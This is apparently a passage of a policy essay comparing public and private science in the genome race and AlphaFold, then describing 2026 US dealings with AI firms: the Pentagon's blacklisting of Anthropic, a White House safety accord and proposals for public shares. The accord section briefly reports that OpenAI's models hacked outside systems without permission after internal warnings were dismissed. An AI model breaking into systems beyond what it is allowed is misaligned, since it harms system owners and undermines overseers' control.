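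The public project, which began in 1990, reduced this problem by mapping the genome first. It divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 bases, worked out where each belonged, and then shotgunned each piece separately, so a mistake could scramble only a small region. Celera, led by the biologist Craig Venter, skipped the map and shotgunned the whole genome at once. It read both ends of longer fragments of known length, and the computer used the rough distance between the two readings to bridge many of the repeats. The public project's leaders had considered and rejected this method, mainly because they feared gaps and errors.

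| | Human Genome Project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Map first, then sequence piece by piece | Sequence everything at once, then assemble |
| Cost | About $300 million for the draft, then $150 million to finish | About $300 million |
| Speed | Draft in 15 months, finished sequence in April 2003 | Nine months of sequencing, draft only |
| Data | Free online, usually within a day | Free to view on conditions, with fees for large users and licences for commercial ones |

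The public project and Celera probably spent similar amounts on their drafts of the human genome, although Celera worked faster, running 300 machines in what Weitzman's *The Celera paper* called a factory-scale project. The common comparison of $3 billion in public money with Celera's $300 million is misleading. NHGRI, the American institute that ran much of the public project, puts total American spending at $2.7 billion, but that also paid for new technology, research on ethics, and the genomes of other species. It estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, including the maps. Celera's figure is less certain because it comes from a teaching page, miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project*, and Celera did not have to pay for the public results it used.

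### What Celera took from the public project

In February 1996 the public project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should post new human DNA sequences online, preferably every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a small worm, who had shared early results to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Some geneticists hated the rule. Maynard Olson favoured open data but thought nobody should have to publish raw results before checking whether the machine was working.

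Governments also had commercial reasons to resist openness. Germany's research ministry had planned to give a group of German companies three months of privileged access to data. It exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the plan after American officials warned that Germany would otherwise not count as part of the project. The public project was open partly because the American and British funders, who paid for 90% of the human sequencing, made openness a condition of taking part.

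Celera could download all of this, while the public project had no such access to Celera's data. The assembly that Celera published in February 2001 combined the two, and scientists argued about how much of it was Celera's own work. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, leaders of three public laboratories, focused on how Celera had used their data. It had cut the public sequences into artificial reads of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by half. Real reads fall at random, and if they cover a genome c times on average, they miss a share of about

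e^(−c)

of it. Random reads that cover the genome twice therefore miss about 14%. Celera's artificial reads also covered the public sequences twice, but because of their even spacing they missed nothing.

Waterston and colleagues tested the effect on chromosome 22. A computer given evenly spaced reads rebuilt half of the chromosome in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. Random reads at the same coverage gave stretches of around 2,000 bases. They concluded that Celera had largely reassembled the public project's work and had not shown that its own method could succeed.

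Replying for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues pointed out that chromosome 22 is only 1% of the genome and that its sequence was already finished, whereas most public data was still rough. When they repeated the test on all the public data and allowed for reading errors, the stretches shrank to 6,800 bases. They argued that Celera's 27 million paired reads had put the pieces in order.

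The reply is convincing about the order of the pieces, but it doesn't establish that Celera could have produced the same draft alone. Istrail and colleagues (2004) later provided better evidence for the method in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison*, which presented an assembly made from Celera's reads and the end sequences of large DNA pieces. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP*, public money had helped pay for such end sequences, and the department had supported the optical design behind Celera's machines. The department helped fund the public project, so it had a reason to stress these contributions, but they seem real. Celera developed a bold method and carried it out quickly, relying on public research at almost every stage.

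### How Celera sped up the public project

Celera's announcement in May 1998 put the public project's survival in doubt. Some people called for an end to federal funding, and a U.S. House committee held a hearing on whether the project was still necessary. Venter suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead.

They decided to go faster. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, they moved the finish from 2005 to 2003 and made a rough draft the immediate priority. They also concentrated the work in five large centres and bought the same new machines that Celera used. (Celera's parent company made the machines, so it profited from both sides of the race.)

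American funding explains less of the acceleration than one might expect. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* lists American funding of $303.8 million in 1998 and $360.6 million in 2000, a rise of 19%, compared with 25% over the previous two years. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its support, but much of the gain in speed must have come from reorganising the work, which the project could have done earlier. This is good evidence that competition helps, and also evidence that a public programme without a rival can be slower than it needs to be.

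Celera had promised to release its data every three months. When critics compared this with the Bermuda rule of daily release, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). Francis Collins, who led the American project, warned Congress that Celera's owners could change their minds. As far as the economist Heidi Williams could establish, Celera released almost none of its data until the 2001 draft, though a few subscribers had early access.

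### What Celera's restrictions cost

From 2001, anyone could look at Celera's sequence, but only after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's genes also had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and by 2003 the project had done this for all of them.

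This gave Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, an unusual chance to measure how restrictions affect later research. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Williams compared them with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

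Those raw gaps overstate the shortfall because the two groups of genes differed from the start. Public researchers had first targeted genes they already thought important, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. After Williams adjusted for the number of papers written about each gene before 2001, the shortfall was roughly 20–30%.

That correction might still have missed some important genes, so Williams added two stricter tests. In the first, she followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose in the first year after the restrictions ended. In the second, she looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene was in, so the timing was close to accidental. The later group soon attracted as many new papers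 each year as the earlier one, but knowledge about it remained roughly a year behind through the end of the data.

The study's evidence is much weaker on products than on research. Williams could see only whether a diagnostic test existed in 2009, not when it first appeared, so neither of the stricter statistical checks covers diagnostics. The finding that Celera's restrictions reduced product development therefore depends on the comparison most open to bias.

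Williams also did not estimate how much sooner the world got the genome because of Celera's entry. A rough calculation suggests that a small speed-up would have been enough to make up for Celera's restrictions. If Celera held 1,047 genes for one year and 635 for two, the total is 2,317 gene-years, or about one month for each of the 27,882 genes. So even if the restrictions had stopped all work on Celera's genes, its entry would have made up for the lost time by making the average gene available a month sooner. The public project moved its 2005 finish date two years earlier. Celera was not the only reason, since John Sulston and Robert Waterston, two of the project's leaders, had already thought they could finish before 2005, but its entry seems likely to account for at least one month.

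Maxson Jones and colleagues write that daily release proved better for innovation than Celera's approach. That is probably true of genes already sequenced, but Celera's approach also helped get the genome sequenced sooner. The restrictions did little harm because a public project ended them within two years. Without that project, Celera could have kept charging for as long as customers would pay. Its database business declined once the same information was free, Venter left in 2002, and Celera gave its data to the public archive in 2005.

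### Why gene patents had a different effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, later asked whether patents on genes did similar damage. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. Because more valuable genes were also more likely to get patents, they also used differences in strictness between patent examiners, which make the outcome partly a matter of luck. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

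The results are consistent with each other if access to information matters more than formal ownership. Any scientist can read a sequence in a published patent application, and patent holders rarely sued academics. Celera's contracts controlled the data itself, and a company had to consider licence terms before it knew whether a gene was valuable. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the studies cover different genes and somewhat different periods.

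The average also hides some harmful patents. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two breast-cancer genes to stop other American laboratories from offering tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent natural DNA.

### The public problem that DeepMind solved

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, so biologists had hoped since the 1960s to calculate the shape from the sequence alone.

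Public science prepared the protein structure problem for computers. American crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971, and Maxson Jones and colleagues describe it as an early way to share structures before publication. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 per structure on average.

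Public science also supplied a fair test. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the real structures. Nobody can train on the answers, because nobody outside the experimenters' laboratories has them. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

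GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, and the other terms use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. Moult regarded a prediction that scored about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

For years the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40. DeepMind first entered in 2018, and its program, AlphaFold, reached a median of 58.9 on them. The next two teams scored 52.5 and 52.4, also with neural networks, so DeepMind was ahead of a field that was already improving quickly. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins, far ahead of every other team.

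AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. University researchers had developed this idea over many years. DeepMind built a network that used attention to process the related sequences and the emerging shape together. Many of those sequences came from free public databases, which exist partly because the genome project established habits of sharing data.

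AlphaFold 2's final training run used 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, or 34,000 core-hours. At Google's cloud price of roughly $1 per core-hour at the time, that would have cost $34,000, which many university laboratories could have afforded. DeepMind's larger advantages were the computing power it could use for failed experiments and the way it organised people. The 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, 19 of them listed as equal contributors. University researchers need papers of their own to get jobs, so a professor would have struggled to keep 19 of them on one program for years.

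### From a free database to restricted code

DeepMind announced its result in November 2020 without publishing the full method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington worked from the outline DeepMind had presented and built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, by June 2021. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but far better than earlier academic programs. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code on 15 July 2021, the same day that *Science* published RoseTTAFold.

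A week later DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body near Cambridge, opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures. A year after that it held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein scientists had catalogued. Companies can use it too. Experiments are still needed because AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and it usually gives a single shape for proteins that move. Still, few companies have given away anything as useful to science. In 2024 Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

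By then DeepMind had become less open. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet had founded in 2021. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, which makes it much more valuable commercially. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code and provided a website that limited users to a few predictions a day. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for researchers against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

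More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind promised the code within six months and released it that November for non-commercial use only, with the trained weights available to academics on request. Within days, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, a program of similar accuracy that anyone, including companies, could use. A consortium led from Columbia University followed with a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. Companies also helped reopen the field, with versions from ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery.

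As of 2026 the AlphaFold database is still free and researchers have several open alternatives to AlphaFold 3, but the best system is probably private. In February Isomorphic reported that its drug-design program was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test, but it published very little about how the program works. Boltz's creators have also formed a company, a public benefit corporation that sells services around its open models. Public researchers can still catch up with what companies publish, though this will be harder if companies publish only results.

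### How far the lesson carries to general AI

The genome race provides part of the comparison between companies and public science that is missing for AI, because both sides had similar sums to spend on a draft genome. Public science matched the company in capability and did better at sharing the benefits, although it needed a rival to make it move quickly. In protein prediction, the company was clearly better at the decisive step. But it began with a problem, a set of examples and a test that no company had much reason to pay for, since its competitors would have gained as much from them as it did.

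A genome has a fixed length, and by 1997 the public project had defined a finished sequence as one with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. Celera's customers therefore knew roughly when its head start would end. General AI has no agreed endpoint. If a public laboratory matched today's best model in two years, companies would have better models by then, so it could not end their advantage as the public genome project could end Celera's. Academics could copy AlphaFold because the final training run was cheap and the method was public, but neither is true of frontier language models.

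A more important difference is that transformative AI could be dangerous. Sequencing the genome two years early harmed almost nobody, so the competition was nearly all beneficial. If a public AI programme made companies hurry in the same way, they might cut back on safety testing. It was also much easier to choose free release for a DNA sequence or a catalogue of protein shapes than it would be for a dangerous model. Neither contest required anyone to withhold a dangerous result, so they don't show which kind of developer would be more restrained.

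The division of labour carries over best to narrower scientific tools, where governments can pay for shared data and let companies and universities compete to use it. CASP's design could also help test general models. An independent body could give every developer the same blind test, using problems that no model had seen in training. It would need dependable funding, which CASP has lacked. In August 2025 *Science* reported that the contest was close to shutting down because its American government grant was running out.

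## The United States government and its AI companies

The American government funds a great deal of science, including the protein-folding contest that almost ran out of money in 2025, but it has left the development of frontier AI models to companies. In 2026 it began to seek more control over those companies, blacklisting one of the leading developers and discussing taking shares in several of them. The developers are still private, but officials now take part in some decisions that companies used to make alone.

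### Soft nationalisation and its levers

Soft nationalisation entered AI policy in 2024, in response to predictions that Washington would take over frontier AI in a new Manhattan Project. Its proponents thought a complete takeover unlikely, for three reasons. The leading laboratories belonged to, or depended on, some of the world's largest companies, whose shareholders would fight back in court. Most officials believed that private competition had given America its lead. The government could also get most of what it wanted more easily by other means. The proponents expected it to gain control gradually, as worries about national security grew, and they listed thirteen groups of levers it might use, from reports and inspections at the mildest to buying a whole company at the most extreme.

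The list is too broad in one respect. The government buys software from thousands of firms and inspects slaughterhouses without nationalising them. When a reader raised this objection, the proponents agreed that many of the levers would not count as nationalisation on their own. A more useful test is how much a company loses by refusing the government. A company that can refuse and carry on much as before still controls its own decisions.

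The levers that Washington has used or discussed run roughly from weak to strong:

| Lever | Example | What a company risks if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each | Losing the contract |
| Voluntary pledges | The White House accord of September 2026 | Bad publicity and official displeasure |
| Security requests | The reported request to pause cryptography research | Little in law, but perhaps a stronger measure later |
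| Equity | OpenAI's reported offer of 5% of its shares | Political pressure, or a law that leaves no choice |
| Compulsory orders | Export controls, the Defense Production Act | Fines and criminal penalties |

The government has already used a compulsory order against a frontier model, and it needed no shares in the developer to impose or lift the order. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions that in early July the Commerce Department removed export controls it had imposed on Anthropic's Fable model.

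### The Genesis Mission

Many dealings between the government and the companies are still friendly. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The Energy Department, which runs the mission, is connecting the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models and automated experiments. In February 2026 it chose 26 problems to work on first, in fields such as fusion and new materials.

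Companies provide much of the technology. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia and Oracle are also building Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, Solstice will have roughly a fifth of the computing capacity that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That would be huge for public science but too small to compete at the frontier.

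The executive order came with no budget. The department announced $320 million in investments in December 2025 and offered researchers another $293 million in March 2026. Together, these sums would cover less than six days of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate. They can pay for much more work on scientific tools, as the low cost of AlphaFold's final training run suggests.

It is too early to judge the results. The order gave the department 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem, which is a modest requirement for a programme with such a large aim, and research productivity is hard to measure. The terms for sharing discoveries may matter more in the long run. The laboratories hold data that taxpayers paid for, and the order tells the department to write rules on who owns and licenses the discoveries made with it. Celera's contracts for genome data showed how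 much such rules can affect later research.

In the Genesis Mission the government chooses the problems, while the companies keep control of their models. The Pentagon wanted more than that.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship as intimate, based on records that the Intercept sued to obtain. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

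In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

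The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the uses Anthropic feared would be illegal, as Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026) noted. The dispute was largely about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract and enforce them. Officials were also worried because, by their account, an Anthropic executive had earlier questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that officials had misunderstood the exchange.

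#### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the Act. One lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue. Officials use this power regularly, and it would have given them faster access to the same Claude that everyone else buys. The other lets the president allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and make a company accept a contract. Governments have used it to ration metals and redirect medical supplies, but courts have hardly tested it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

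Whether the second power covers Claude depends on what the government demands. If it had ordered Anthropic to supply the existing model without the two contractual bans, it could have argued that this was the same product on different terms, since the model's weights would not change. Anthropic could have answered that the bans were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version. The Act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make, and the regulations normally let companies reject such orders. Rozenshtein thought that both sides had a case but that the Act's broad wording slightly favoured the government.

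An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a court might decide that the First Amendment protects a developer's training choices as speech. In 2016 a judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. That case involved a weaker law, but it suggests judges hesitate to make companies work against their own products.

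The administration never tested any of this. By 27 February it had apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if companies gave in first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warning that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

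#### The blacklisting

Trump instead ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order included the Energy Department, which had named the company as a Genesis partner ten weeks earlier. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might expose it to spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

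The ban on contractors made the blacklisting powerful. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue that spring, so the company could easily afford to lose it. Losing every customer that also sells to the military would be far worse. Anthropic put the possible damage at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

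Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

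The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions for ever.

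Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the law means deliberate deception, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being formally labeled a security threat.

The two rulings can both stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it had punished Anthropic for its views, while the majority in Washington thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on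 Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### Who gained from the dispute

In practice the Pentagon has mostly got its way. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to finish within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI had announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the February deadline. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost any influence they gave it over what the military does.

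The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". It thinks people who answer to voters should set the terms of war. That is a strong argument about the Pentagon's own purchases, and even Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in its payroll office. Rozenshtein preferred that Congress write rules on military AI, which would give the public a say without leaving the decision to either Hegseth or Amodei.

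The episode comes closer to soft nationalisation than any other in 2026, because the government used its power over other companies to make Anthropic's refusal extremely expensive. But the government did not gain control of Anthropic, which refused, kept most of its customers and completed its record share listing nine months later. A smaller developer with the same principles might not have survived.

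### The accord of September 2026

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed a safety agreement with Trump at the White House. The other companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for developers of frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems without permission.
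2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The design should help when safety staff see a problem but managers ignore it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a board committee received such warnings directly, it could at least not claim later that it was unaware of them.

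The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows for later laws.

The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have standards to measure the controls against. A more lasting weakness is that the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, and the accord's four layers do not include publishing their findings. The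 accord could make the companies more careful, but it gives outsiders little new power to change what the companies do.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and the companies had told the government about them. The request had no legal force, so it tested how far the companies would comply voluntarily.

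The two companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

On the evidence so far, the companies made the decision and did part of what the agency wanted. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this they would have done anyway. The agency has a good reason for caution, since banks and hospitals take years to replace their encryption and criminals could use a published attack at once. But it also has its own interest in secrecy, because a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for spying. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research,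 arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

The NSA has been in a similar position before. In the late 1970s it tried to discourage university researchers from publishing new codes, and in 1981 an academic panel proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review. Publication continued, and modern internet security grew out of that work. The precedent favours openness, but the research of that period mostly produced better ways to protect information, whereas some of the new findings are ways to defeat existing protections.

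The request also makes it harder to claim that state control would make AI either more or less cautious. In February one part of the government punished a company for keeping limits on its model, and in December another part asked the same company for more restraint.

### Proposals for public shares

In June 2026, politicians who agree on little else began to discuss public ownership of part of the AI industry. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed that the public take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that on 5 June Trump told journalists the government might take stakes in the same three companies. Trump called the idea "a beautiful thing" and said a few days later that he would invite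 12 or 15 executives to discuss it.

On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. According to Deutscher, OpenAI had raised the idea with the White House more than a year before. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, adds that Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same, which would have kept OpenAI from being at a disadvantage.

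The plans differ enormously in size. These figures use the companies' valuations at the time and a population of 340 million:

| | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, valued at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Anthropic, valued at $965 billion | $48.3 billion | $483 billion |
| Both, per American | About $270 | About $2,700 |

A real 50% stake would be worth less than the table suggests, because investors would pay less for companies that the government had half taken over.

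None of these plans appears to have become a law or a signed agreement by early December 2026. Deutscher reported in July that even the 5% plan might need an act of Congress. The September accord covers safety controls but not shares, and Anthropic's October filing reserves no class of stock for the government.

Reports about Anthropic's position differ. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited press reports in June that officials had held preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later, Deutscher reported that OpenAI had made the offer and described the government's plans for other developers as only a possibility. The two accounts could both be true, because the talks Thierer described covered profit-sharing as well as shares. Neither Thierer nor Deutscher reported that Anthropic had offered stock.

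The administration already owns parts of other companies. In 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, and in May 2026 it took stakes in nine developers of quantum computers. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which brings in little money but lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. An ordinary small stake can bring in more money but generally gives the government less power.

### The argument over ownership

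#### Gains and votes

Supporters of public shares in AI companies argue that AI may move income from workers to the companies' owners. If it does, the shares would pay the most when more people had lost wages and needed the money. Alaska has paid its residents a similar yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund built on oil revenue.

The federal government already taxes a company's taxable profits at 21%, a far larger claim on profits than a 5% holding. A stake, however, gains value before the company makes any profit, and accountants cannot reduce it. But a government that wanted more money from AI could also raise it from all companies without choosing which ones to own, which is one of Thierer's alternatives.

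Government shareholdings would give the public less of a voice than supporters hope. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote at Anthropic, so a government with 5% of the ordinary voting stock would have about 2.5% of that vote. Owning half of the ordinary voting stock would bring about 25%, unless Congress also rewrote the voting rules. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints all the directors, so a shareholder with 5% could not choose any of them.

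#### The owner as regulator

A government that owns shares also has a reason to protect their price. Suppose a new safety rule would lower OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. With 5% of the company, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper, which is small for a federal budget. With 50%, it would lose $43 billion, and if citizens received dividends, voters would feel part of the loss. Officials would then hesitate to adopt the rules that a dangerous technology most needs. They might also favor companies that had given the government shares. After the blacklisting of Anthropic, executives have reason to take that possibility seriously. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), by Mike Masnick, describes the 5% as payment for avoiding Trump's attacks.

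Owning shares in AI companies does give a government a conflict of interest, but a government that relies on these companies for tax revenue, military systems and economic growth already has reasons to regulate them leniently. A passive fund kept independent of the regulators would add less to the problem than a stake that the White House managed directly.

Masnick also asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. A government that owned a large stake would find it harder to let the company fail, and lenders who expected a rescue would lend more freely. Before 2008, investors expected the government to rescue the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac if they got into trouble, although no law promised this, and the government eventually took them over. A government can also rescue a company it doesn't already own. The United States held no shares in General Motors before the 2008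 financial crisis, but it rescued the company and lost about $11 billion.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) see an opportunity in such a collapse. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that both companies began with public-spirited aims but came to serve investors, and that the public should take them over if investors abandon them. The government would certainly pay less at that point, but it would also take on the companies' compute commitments, which are roughly $800 billion for Anthropic. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the same two writers share the senator's worry about concentrated power but reject his proposal to take half the stock.

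#### Thierer's case against government control

Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes every form of public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and argues that both replace competition with political judgment. In his view, many companies have to try different designs and business models because nobody knows in advance which will work. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials must decide which firms deserve support and which uses matter. He also cites the history of government control over communications technology as a warning that public ownership would harm innovation and free speech. He would address AI's risks through general taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

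The best American example of public ownership is the telephone system, which the federal government took over in August 1918 and returned to its private owners a year later. Long-distance rates rose by 20% within the first six months, though wartime inflation explains some of the increase. One year is too short to show what public ownership does to innovation.

Thierer's argument is stronger against Sanders's plan than against a small passive fund, which would not have to choose technologies. It also links ownership and control too closely. The Pentagon tried to dictate the terms on which a company sells its model without owning any of the company. Someone who fears political interference in AI therefore has as much reason to worry about procurement rules and emergency powers as about government shareholdings.

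#### Ackerman's case for nationalisation

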